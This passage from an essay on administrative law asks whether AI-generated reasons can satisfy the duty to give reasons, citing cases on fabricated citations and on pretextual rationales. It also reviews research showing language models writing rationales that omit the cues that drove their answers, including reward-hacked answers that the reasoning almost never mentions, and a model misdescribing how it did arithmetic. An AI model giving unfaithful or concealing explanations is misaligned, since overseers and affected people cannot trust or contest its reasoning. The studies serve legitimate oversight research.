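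The citations take up only a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and the court had many other grounds for holding the changes likely arbitrary and capricious. HHS had banned content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors without defining the word. It had not addressed evidence that abstinence-only teaching generally does not work. It demanded proven programs built around body literacy while acknowledging a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. It relied on a Supreme Court decision about schools to justify a right for parents to withdraw their children, but did not explain why that decision was relevant to programs outside schools. It also cut the grant period from five years to two without mentioning its earlier view that a shorter period was not enough, and did not acknowledge how far its policy had changed.

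The cancellation letters gave boilerplate reasons. HHS told grantees that, after reviewing all their material, it believed "some curricula normalize adolescent sexual activity and are not age appropriate". Hennepin County could only guess what it had done wrong. At the hearing, the government's lawyers offered more moderate readings of the new conditions. The court thought these readings might be sensible but disregarded them because the agency had not given them when it made its decision.

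Genuine citations would probably not have saved the policy. A competent language model could have fixed some of the notices' other defects, for instance by defining each term and acknowledging each change from the previous notices. But better drafting could not have supplied evaluations of body-literacy programs that nobody had carried out. The notices needed that evidence, and whoever or whatever wrote them used false references in its place.

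The ruling is preliminary. The court did not have the full administrative record (the material before the agency when it decided), and the government hardly defended the policy on its merits. In *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. He did not reinstate the cancelled grants, because his court's jurisdiction over them was uncertain.

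### KMG Wires

In the Indian case, the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment order on 6 October 2025. The order had put KMG Wires's income at 279 million rupees instead of the 31 million the company had declared. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the judgment.

Most of the difference, about 227 million rupees, came from loans that the company's directors had made to it. The tax officer counted balances carried over from earlier years as income and supported this by citing three court decisions that did not exist. The company's lawyer argued that several real decisions, including some from the same court, supported the opposite conclusion. The officer had not shown the company how he reached the figure or warned it that he might add this sum.

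The remaining 22 million rupees were for purchases from a supplier who, according to the order, had not replied to an inquiry. But the supplier had replied 19 days before the order, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns.

ThePrint, carrying a news agency report, described the three cases as AI-generated. The judges were more careful, saying that the tax authority had to show where the cases came from. They added that officials with judicial functions must verify AI results before relying on them. They also found that the treatment of the supplier's reply breached natural justice, the common-law principle of fair procedure, though an officer could have overlooked the reply without using AI.

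The tax authority had already issued a correction to deal with the missing judgments, and it argued that the addition was right anyway. The court did not decide whether the addition was right and sent the case back. It required the officer to hold a hearing, write a "speaking order" (the Indian term for a reasoned decision) that dealt with everything the company had submitted, and give at least seven days' notice of any judgment he relied on. The notice requirement provides a check with little extra work for the officer, because the other side's lawyer has every reason to look up each case. In *MS J M Jain Prop Sh Jeetmal Choraria versus Union of India*, the Delhi High Court followed the ruling and told tax departments to verify all judgments before they issue notices or finalise assessments.

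In both countries, the invented sources appeared alongside other serious faults, so neither ruling settles what happens when an otherwise sound decision contains one false reference. According to legal scholar Paul Daly's post *You Couldn't Make it Up* on his blog Administrative Law Matters, a Quebec court that quashed a partly AI-written arbitration award in 2026 suggested that a peripheral error might not invalidate an award. A false reference for the company's postal address would presumably be peripheral, unlike one for the meaning of "profiling".

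### Whether a confident answer is a reasoned one

A model's answer may lack the reasoning that the law requires even if every citation is real. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (March 2026), the American law professor Cary Coglianese compared language models to the kind of taxi driver who confidently tells passengers how to fix the city's potholes or achieve world peace. He asked ChatGPT whether the US Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit for ozone in the air, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60.

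According to Coglianese, the head of the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer alone. The agency would need a record showing that officials had reviewed the health evidence, considered alternatives (including keeping the current limit), and explained their choice. This is a fair reading of *State Farm*, and a court would very likely agree. His supporting premises are more open to question.

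One of the essay's premises is that language models predict probable words instead of comparing the consequences of different policies. That describes a chatbot answering a short question reasonably well, but it is less convincing for a current model that searches a case file, runs calculations and drafts a comparison of several options. A later version of the essay, The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, extends the warning to "emerging agentic AI tools", meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps, but does not argue separately why the premise holds for them. In any case, a court would look for the comparison in the record. The fact that a program predicted the words matters much less if the figures are real and officials have weighed them.

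Another premise is that how confident a model's output sounds is no guide to whether it is right. Coglianese gives the example of two college football games on New Year's Day 2026. Before they were played, Google's Gemini generated reports that Indiana had won one and Georgia the other. Indiana did win, but Georgia lost. Both reports had the same tone, so the premise holds, though it is equally true of many human officials. The change is that ten careful pages no longer suggest that somebody spent a few days on a case.

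Coglianese also argues that before an agency relies on a tool, it must validate it, meaning show that it works well enough for the purpose. The agency can do this for a repeatable task by testing the tool against real outcomes or human decisions, but not for a one-off choice such as the national ozone limit. He accepts that relying on a validated tool may be lawful, and thinks that deliberately refusing to use one that has proved better than humans would almost certainly be arbitrary.

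Classifying AI systems falls between those cases. Authorities will see many admissions programs and CV sorters, so they can compare a model's labels with those of experts. But the experts have only draft guidelines and no court rulings to work from, so a high score would show agreement with them more than legal correctness. The score would also give the admissions firm no information about its own product. Article 18 entitles the firm to the exact grounds of the decision, and a tool's agreement with experts 19 times out of 20 is not one of them. Validation can justify using a model to reach a label, but the authority would still have to give the firm reasons for that label.

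His most relevant example is also a classification task. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked a language model which contracts of the US veterans' health system were not "directly supporting patient care". The model apparently marked contracts for critical safety equipment for cancellation. It had the wording of the contracts but did not account for what would happen if the hospitals lost the services or had to provide them in-house. A model that has only the terms of service for the admissions program is in a similar position, even if it writes well.

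### The case that a model could improve official reasons

Daly is more optimistic, and in the same post calls himself "increasingly bullish" about AI in public administration. He repeats his suggestion that tools such as ChatGPT or Claude could help officials give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than those they could write alone. These are the three qualities in *Vavilov*. Unaided officials are a sensible baseline, since the official in *Vavilov* failed the test without any AI.

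Administrative Law Matters' *New Paper* (2024) summarises an earlier paper in which Daly argues that tribunals are a good place to experiment because governments created them to decide cases efficiently. He lists possible uses from least to most audacious, starting with better websites and sorting files and ending with drafting decisions and, "conceivably", making them. The claim about better reasons seems most plausible for drafting. An official who has already studied the admissions program can ask a model which of the firm's objections the draft has not answered, and then answer them. A proper test of the claim would give the same files to officials with and without a model, and have people who know the files judge the results. Daly also warns that a lazy official may let the model make the decision.

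In *Vavilov and Generative AI*, the law professor Robert Diab goes further and argues that a decision made by a model could be reasonable under Canadian law if its reasons meet the standard for human decisions. On this view, *Vavilov* is about how cogent the stated reasons are, not how they were generated. The main objection is that the true basis of such a decision lies in an opaque technical process. Whether this matters legally depends on whether the stated reasons have to be the real ones. Even on Diab's view, the reasons must fit the facts and the law, which the texts in Washington and Mumbai failed to do.

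Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They are responding to scholars and judges who want to use the models to interpret statutes and contracts, a few of whom would also let models decide whole cases and write the opinions. Justice Melissa Perry (2025) of the Federal Court of Australia treats the use of generative AI to provide reasons as high-risk. These warnings are stronger objections to Diab's proposal than to the drafting help that Daly describes, where an official has already worked through the file.

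*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, argues that a generated decision issued without meaningful human involvement cannot satisfy the duty to give reasons, because the text does not reveal which factors produced the decision or how much weight they had. It also argues that if an official scrutinises the draft and adopts it, even without changing a word, the reasons become the official's own. The authority then does not have to explain how the model works. For example, if a draft refuses a building permit because the house would stand too close to the boundary, both the official and a court can check the distance on the plans.

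This rule is workable for facts of that kind, but harder to apply to a phrase like "materially influences", where checking the draft means thinking through the question again. The article concedes that officials are tempted to sign a convincing draft without rethinking the question, and that in practice outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they rethought it.

It also points out that EU law requires less explanation for decisions that follow a consistent practice, and that models have difficulty with new rules because there are no past decisions to train on. When authorities issue the first orders under Article 6 after December 2027, they will have no established practice to refer to, so they will need to explain their classifications more fully. A model will have few, if any, real decisions from which to learn how to write these explanations.

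## Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

A justification gives good grounds for a result, while an explanation describes what caused it. Suppose an official orders the admissions firm to treat its program as high-risk because the program ranks applicants, which is profiling. If it does rank them, the order is justified. But the official may have decided after reading a hostile newspaper story about the firm, and noticed the ranking feature only while looking for a reason to give. The stated reason would then justify the order but be false as an explanation of it.

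In Diab's view, a model's decision can be reasonable if its stated reasons are cogent. This treats the duty to give reasons as a duty to justify the decision. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU also require some explanation of why the decision was made. They hold public bodies strictly to the reasons they gave at the time, but seldom investigate whether officials actually decided for those reasons.

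### Reasons have to come with the decision

The American rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a utility holding company. While the SEC was reviewing the plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have become stock with a much higher book value in the new company. The SEC refused to let the shares convert, saying that it was only applying principles of fairness that the courts had already laid down.

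The Supreme Court found that the courts had laid down no such principle. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule against managers. The Court accepted that the SEC might have the power to adopt such a rule. But the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order, so the Court could not uphold the order on that basis.

Appeal courts are more lenient with lower courts and will affirm a judgment that reaches the right result for the wrong reasons. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that judges also uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated. The Court in *Chenery* treated agencies differently because Congress has entrusted some judgements to them alone, and a court that supplied a missing judgement would be doing the agency's job. A similar objection applies to a language model.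 The authority has to judge whether the "weak transcript" flag materially influences an admissions officer, and a model that writes a paragraph about it has not made that judgement on the authority's behalf.

Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the Court was only requiring the SEC to use more words. His complaint had some merit. When the case came back in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote for the Court that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. In the 1940s, an agency recasting its rationale at least had to pay people to think about the case again. A model can produce new grounds in seconds, so the rule now does less to slow down an agency that wants to keep its decision and change only the stated reasons.

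*Chenery* concerned arguments by an agency's lawyers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to an agency's own officials. In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended a program that protected from deportation many people who had been brought to the United States as children. The only reason she gave was that the program was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum with further reasons, such as the importance of sending a message of robust enforcement.

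The U.S. Supreme Court disregarded the new reasons. The department could have elaborated on Duke's reason or made a new decision with new reasons, but it could not add new reasons to the old decision. If it could, the Court thought, the people affected would be unable to respond in time, and litigants and judges would have to chase "a moving target".

If a US agency sent the admissions firm two lines of reasons and had a model write six pages after the firm sued, the six pages would not count. But the Court also wrote that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and the rule does not exclude a text because a model wrote it. Even if the model wrote its label before its rationale, making the rationale a post hoc account of how it chose the label, the reasons are on time under *Regents* if an official reads both before issuing the order.

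The leading English case is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A family who had left Greece asked the council for housing and said that relatives there had harassed them. The council refused because, its letter said, it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. In court, a housing officer said he had assumed it had happened but thought the family could reasonably have stayed anyway. The Court of Appeal would not let the council substitute this for the reason in its letter. It said that evidence given after a decision should generally clarify the stated reasons, not contradict them.

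The officer may well have been telling the truth about how he decided. The council still lost, because the reasons in its letter bound it even if they were not the real ones. *Ermakov* is therefore poor authority for the view that the law always requires the true explanation.

EU law has a similar rule. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle give its reasons together with the decision, and that it cannot make up for omitting them by disclosing them in court. It may still expand on reasons it has already given. National law can be more lenient. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority supply missing reasons until proceedings end in the last court that examines the facts. It is unclear whether a German authority could do this for an order under the AI Act, since the duty to state exact grounds comes from EU law. If it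 could, it would have less incentive to work out its grounds before acting, because a model could draft them later.

### How far courts look behind the reasons

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that fixed the fees of agents at the Kansas City stockyards. Opponents of the order had questioned him under oath about how he reached his decision, including how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened. Judges may not be questioned in that way, and the Court thought officials who decide cases deserve the same respect.

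*Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) added an exception. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis without recording why, although Congress allowed such a route only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The government defended the decision with sworn statements written for the lawsuit. Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, rejected them as post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the full administrative record. He repeated that courts should usually avoid inquiring into officials' minds. A challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning officials who made findings at the time, but if they made none, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision.

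Written findings therefore protect officials from having to testify. An authority that attached a page of generated findings to every order would get this protection with almost no effort, even if no official had thought about any of them. It would also benefit from the presumption of regularity, the courts' assumption that officials have done their jobs properly. However, some US courts have stopped extending this presumption to the current administration, for reasons documented in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026).

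The difference between justification and explanation is clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court held that the choice was reasonable and reasonably explained, given the evidence on response rates and data quality, so Ross would have won if only the justification had mattered.

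Ross lost because of his explanation. The government had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. These showed that he had begun working on the citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights had anything to do with it. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Ross's staff tried two other government offices before the Department of Justice agreed to ask for the data, and they contributed heavily to its letter. The Court concluded that the only stated reason seemed contrived, and sent the decision back.

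The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. The majority kept its exception narrow, so officials may still arrive with preferences, ask lawyers to find legal support for them, and have further reasons they do not state.

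An official who prompts a model to "write the strongest case that this program is high-risk" is giving it much the same task as the policy director had. The prompt alone would not be enough to invalidate an order, because the official may have honestly reached that view and want help arguing it. It would be much more damaging if the record contained no other evidence of anyone's reasons, or if it showed the official requesting justifications until one looked defensible. Ross's staff left emails and memos over many months, whereas a model's user may leave a single chat log, which the authority may not keep.

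The nearest equivalent in EU law is misuse of powers, one of the grounds on which the Court of Justice can annul an act under Article 263 TFEU. The challenger needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that an institution acted solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. Challengers rarely succeed, since they usually have far fewer than 12,000 pages to draw on.

### The argument against generated rationales

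Someone who wants to exclude generated reasons altogether could argue as follows:

1. The reasons that a public body states must be the grounds on which it decided.
2. Nobody has shown that a generated rationale states those grounds.
3. A generated rationale therefore fails to satisfy the duty to give reasons.

The conclusion follows only if the authority has to prove that its reasons are genuine. At present the challenger has to show that they are not, both under *Overton Park* and when alleging misuse of powers. A reasonable argument for shifting the burden to the authority is that courts trust officials because of their training, their oaths and the penalties for lying, none of which applies to a model. But a judge would have to decide to shift it, because the existing cases do not require it.

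A defender of generated reasons can also dispute that the stated reasons must be the actual grounds of the decision. On this view, an institution has no mind that could hold its true grounds, so its reasons are the ones it adopts, whatever caused the draft. Ministers, for example, sign letters that civil servants wrote, and the wording may come from a template or a colleague's hunch. EU law partly supports this view. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), the Court of Justice held that the reasons and the operative part of a Commission decision form an indivisible whole, and that the commissioners must adopt both together, whoever drafted them.

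Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on AI systems in *Follow the Norm*, arguing that accountability depends on the explanation an actor offers to those who judge it, not on processes nobody can observe. Even a post hoc rationale is therefore useful evidence, in their view. However, when they trained three small models further on rules that favoured breaking norms, the models' rationales in moral dilemmas shifted from safety towards self-interest. A change in the standing instructions could override this shift. The reasons an authority adopts may therefore partly reflect choices by whoever trained or configured the model, and the official who signs may know nothing about those choices.

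*Commerce* also limits the reply. Ross had adopted the voting-rights rationale in writing and on time, and the Court still rejected it. So adopting reasons has to mean that someone with the power to decide relied on them when issuing the decision. The premise survives in that weaker form, and an official can meet it by checking a generated draft and deciding on the grounds it gives. But if the authority issues a model's label as its decision with no official involved, no official has relied on the reasons, and whether they are genuine depends on whether the text reflects how the model arrived at the label.

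### The double-standard reply

The natural defence of a language model whose stated reasons are not its real ones is that people also misstate their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave the position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

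In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We accept explanations from people in terms of beliefs and aims, without needing to know what their neurons were doing, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that roughly the same kind of explanation should be enough for algorithms.

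In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that when an examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that the stated reasons match the thinking behind the denial, and even the examiner may not know. Agencies' paperwork therefore holds experts to account only for what they say they did. But he also warns that a model may cite factors that did not determine its output, or evidence that is not in the record, and thinks AI may make post hoc rationalisation worse.

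The stocking experiment is not enough to support the reply. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice and had to make one up. An official who works through the four conditions with the product file open can base the decision on real differences and consult notes made along the way. The official may still misreport the reasons, but the experiment does not show how often that happens.

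Even if officials and models misreported their reasons equally often, it could make sense to treat them differently because an official is personally responsible. Courts can order the official to testify in the cases that *Overton Park* allows, and an employer can discipline an official who lied. A model has no job or reputation to lose. This is a good argument for requiring a named person to take responsibility for each decision, but it does not establish that the person's stated reasons would be more likely to be the real ones.

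A flaw in a model also affects more cases than one examiner's prejudice does, because it affects every case the model handles. Caputo sees an advantage here, since correcting a shared model improves all its later decisions, while correcting one examiner on appeal barely improves the system. That advantage arises only once somebody has found the flaw. Until then, the flaw produces the same plausible reasons in thousands of files, and there is no colleague whose different decisions might expose the problem.

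Shared errors are a particular danger in classification because the provider and the authority may use the same model. Suppose the admissions firm's model overlooks the ranking feature and writes a case for the exemption. If the market surveillance authority checks the file with the same model, it will probably overlook the feature too. The law relies on the authority to review the file independently, and two human readers, even biased ones, would rarely miss all the same things.

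The best answer to the reply is probably that a model can be re-run. An authority can delete the ranking feature from the description and see whether the label changes, but it can't make an official forget a file and then judge it again with one fact changed. Caputo recommends a version of this test, in which claims about what drove a decision are checked against the system's behaviour in similar cases. Asking for this evidence from models and not from people isn't a double standard, because people can't provide it.

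If the model still labels the program high-risk after the ranking feature is removed, the stated reason may have been false, or the program may also be high-risk on another ground. The authority also needs to use the same version of the model and the same prompt, and to run the test several times, because outputs vary. These are practical problems, and an authority cannot object that critics expect too much of it if it has never tried the test.

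### Pasquale and Malgieri's case for exclusion

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, argue for keeping generated text out of administrative decisions. Their example is a hypothetical system for US disability benefits. Software scores an application by how closely its words resemble those in successful past claims. An applicant might lose 50 points for being able to walk, or only 25 if the medical record mentions a walker and a walking limit of 300 feet. After enough training, the scoring contains so many exceptions to exceptions that nobody can explain a result. The agency then asks a generative model to write an explanation in the style of past decisions.

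Pasquale and Malgieri think that fixing any errors or bias in the explanation would not be enough. The explanation would still lack authenticity, because the program that wrote it had no part in the decision. They call this an "insuperable normative hurdle". An applicant who received such an explanation would be contesting reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

This objection is convincing for the system they describe, because the scoring program produced the result and the writing program's explanation is only a guess. A market surveillance authority would have the same problem if it used a risk score to pick out entries in the EU database, treated a high score as a finding, and had a chatbot write the grounds. The objection is weaker when one model reads the file and produces both the label and the reasons, since the reasons may then have influenced the label. Pasquale and Malgieri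 would reject that too, because they hold that language models only predict the next word and cannot apply law to facts. Like Coglianese's premise about word prediction, that argument does not settle whether the reasoning is sound.

They also argue that writing reasons can change the writer's mind, a point that does not depend on any view of the technology. A judge with a snap judgement and a hazy memory of the statute has to go back to the sources to write the opinion, and may find that the first view was wrong. This objection grows stronger as AI improves, because tools that are better at arguing for the first view are more likely to cut this process short. It also applies to the most innocent use of a model, where an official has already decided and only wants a draft. However, many judges and ministers already leave the drafting to clerks and staff. Requiring officials to note their own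 grounds before using a chatbot would also preserve much of the benefit without a ban.

Pasquale and Malgieri allow some automation without reasons. In their example, delay is a serious harm. Of one year's applications, 36% succeeded at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. They would let software grant urgent, obvious claims outside the normal legal process, but never refuse a plausible one. They add that an award with harmful side effects may not qualify for this treatment. That exception may cover a finding of "not high-risk", which favours the provider, because exempting the admissions program would take protections away from every applicant it assesses.

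### The same text from three sources

Three identical orders to the admissions firm could each correctly classify the program as high-risk because it ranks applicants by predicted success, yet be produced differently. An official might write the first after finding the ranking feature. A model might write the other two, with its label depending on that feature in the second and on the firm's foreign-sounding name in the third.

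If reasons only had to justify the decision, all three orders would be equally good. The firm can dispute each in the same way, and a court that checks the facts and the law will uphold each one. Pasquale and Malgieri would accept only the official's order. Someone who cares whether the reasons explain the decision, but not who wrote them, would also accept the order from the model that responded to the ranking feature.

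If the firm relies on the order and removes the ranking, so that the program only copies grades into a table, the official would probably accept the exemption, and the model that had responded to the ranking would probably no longer output "high-risk". The model that had responded to the name would again output "high-risk", with a new reason. Under that model, a rival with the same ranking feature but a more familiar name would have escaped the label. False reasons do not make the original order incorrect, but they mislead the firm about what to change and hide unequal treatment.

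Having an official check the text would solve only part of this. The official would confirm that the program ranks applicants and could honestly adopt that as the reason for the order. But if the model forwards only the foreign firms' files as high-risk, the official will sign well-founded orders against them and never see the rival's file.

The firm would struggle to prove any of this from the order. *Commerce* is an awkward precedent, because Ross's staff had looked for a pretext, whereas here nobody was pretending. A claim of misuse of powers would face the same difficulty, since no official had an improper purpose. In the United States, *State Farm* fits better, because it bars an agency from relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A firm's name is plainly such a factor, whether or not anyone meant it to count. To prove that its name affected the classification,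 the firm would need access to the model, so that it could submit the same file under a different name.

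## Whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer. If a model labels the admissions program high-risk because of the firm's foreign-sounding name, but gives as its reason that the program ranks applicants, its rationale is unfaithful. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is the degree to which the reasons convince a reader, and from accuracy, which here means that the label is right. Any of these can be present without the others. In the examples below, the program does rank applicants by predicted success, so "high-risk" is the right label.

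| Label | What produced it | What the model writes | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (right) | The ranking feature | The program ranks applicants, which is profiling | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk (right) | A column headed "rank" | One column is headed "rank" | Yes | No |
| High-risk (right) | The firm's name | The program ranks applicants, which is profiling | No | Yes |
| High-risk (right) | The firm's name | The program is a medical device | No | No |
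| Not high-risk (wrong) | A statement that an officer makes the final decision | An officer makes the final decision | Yes | Yes |
| Not high-risk (wrong) | The word "simple" in the brochure | The brochure calls the program simple | Yes | No |
| Not high-risk (wrong) | The user's remark that the firm expects an exemption | The program performs a narrow procedural task | No | Yes |
| Not high-risk (wrong) | The user's remark that the firm expects an exemption | Universities do not provide education | No | No |

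The sentence about profiling appears twice, once as a faithful rationale and once as an unfaithful one. An official can judge plausibility by reading the rationale and accuracy by checking the file against the law, but testing faithfulness requires access to the model. A faithful rationale can also be wrong, as when the model relies on the officer's final decision. This is a relatively good kind of mistake because the faulty step is written down and a lawyer can correct it.

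Faithfulness is a matter of degree. If the ranking and the name both pushed the model towards "high-risk", a rationale that cites only the ranking gives a true reason but leaves out the unequal treatment.

### Measuring what a rationale leaves out

Researchers usually cannot look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they create one. They change a single factor in the input, see whether the answer changes, and then read the rationale for any mention of that factor. The basic measure is the unmentioned share:

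$$U = \frac{\text{cases where the factor flips the label and the rationale never mentions it}}{\text{cases where the factor flips the label}}$$

Suppose an authority submits 200 product files twice, once under a foreign-sounding firm name and once under a familiar one. The label changes in 20 of the pairs, and in 19 of those the rationale never mentions the name. The name therefore changed the label in only 10% of the pairs, but the rationale left it out in 95% of those. Both figures matter because how often a model is biased is a separate problem from how often its rationales omit the bias.

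A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the flips may be due to chance. The authority therefore needs a control run that resubmits each file unchanged. If the label flips in 12 of 200 cases in that run, chance could account for more than half of the 20 flips, and a rationale isn't unfaithful for omitting a factor that had no effect.

The test also has to define what counts as a mention. For example, "The provider is a firm based in Ostrava" states the fact suspected of influencing the label but doesn't give it as a reason. Researchers often have another language model sort such cases, and the strictness of the rule can change the result considerably.

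### Planting a cue

The best-known experiments add a cue to the prompt that suggests a particular answer but should not affect the model's choice. The researchers ask a question first without the cue and then with it, keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer, and check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with cues that favoured a particular answer. When the right answer in every worked example was "(A)", the models chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Of 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, only one mentioned the cue. In a test on social stereotypes, the models weighed the same evidence differently when the researchers swapped the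 people it described, much as happens with the foreign-sounding firm.

Those models are now very old and had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, repeated the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* with two models that write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and six kinds of cue. One cue was a statement in the prompt that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another was the answer itself, placed in a file's metadata, and a third was a statement in the prompt that the user had obtained the answer without authorisation.

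When the cue had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and R1's in 39%. Both models mentioned the cue less often on the harder test. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning (about 2,060 tokens against 1,440), so brevity did not cause the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also tried to get a model to mention the cue more often by rewarding it for correct answers on problems that called for more reasoning. The share of answers that mentioned the cue rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a cue pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to give that answer in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time.

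A provider's employee who types "we believe this product is exempt, please write the assessment" gives the model a cue similar to the professor's opinion. The model is unlikely to list that remark among the grounds in the resulting file. Both models in the 2025 experiment are several generations older than those that firms use now, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of current rates.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

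Researchers can also test whether the model used its written reasoning at all. They stop the chain of thought after, say, its second sentence and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full text, the remaining sentences probably did not affect it. In a variant, they insert a mistake, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer reflects the mistake.

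*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, changed its final answer. The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning than smaller ones.

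A tester could edit the model's reasoning about the admissions program partway through, replacing "the program ranks applicants" with "the program only copies grades". If the label stays "high-risk", the model had probably either chosen it before that point or based it on the original file instead of the written reasoning.

A rationale can pass this test and still be incomplete. The sentence about ranking may influence the label, but the firm's name may also influence it without appearing in the rationale. Failing the test is ambiguous too, because the first sentence may already contain everything the model needed. The tester must also be able to edit the chain of thought, which many commercial services hide.

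### Changing one fact in the file

The tests most directly relevant to eligibility decisions change the facts of the case without editing the reasoning. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies one to clinical trials, where a model reads a patient's record and a trial's entry criteria and decides whether the patient qualifies. This task is similar in form to classification under Article 6, which also involves written conditions with exclusions, a file that may have gaps, and a yes-or-no result that someone may want to contest.

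The model must give its decision and name the "pivotal conditions", the facts on which the decision turns. The researchers then construct a minimally different case in which those conditions no longer hold, and run the model again. If a patient was ineligible only because the trial requires stage IV cancer, the decision should change when the cancer reaches stage IV. With $d_j$ as the original decision in case $j$, $d'_j$ as the new one and $n$ as the number of cases tested, the score is

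$$\text{PivotalFlipRate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[d_j \neq d'_j]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. A decision-maker whose stated conditions really are pivotal scores 1.

The study drew on 552 patient–trial pairs from one collection and 363 from another. It found that language-model matchers were reasonably accurate but applied the same policy inconsistently and wrote rationales that were unfaithful to their decisions. The paper argues that better accuracy or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success rate) would not fix these problems.

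PivotalFlipRate detects stated reasons that made no difference to the label, while the unmentioned share detects factors that affected the label but that the model left out. For example, a model might label a program high-risk only if the program ranks applicants and the firm also has a foreign-sounding name. If the model cites only the ranking, it gets a perfect PivotalFlipRate score, because the label changes when the tester removes the ranking. The tester would have to swap the names to find that they also affect the label.

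Neither calculation requires known correct answers, because each compares the model's outputs only with each other. An authority could therefore run both on Article 6 files today, before any court has ruled on what "materially influences" means. However, the changed file has to be realistic. If the tester deletes the ranking feature but leaves a brochure that advertises "our proven ranking engine", a model that still answers "high-risk" is not making an error.

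### Inspecting the model's internals

All these tests infer causes from a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers try to observe the causes directly, in the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and writing a token.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a stand-in for the model from more interpretable components, traced which components contributed to an answer, and then suppressed or boosted some of those in the real model to test whether its output changed as predicted. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

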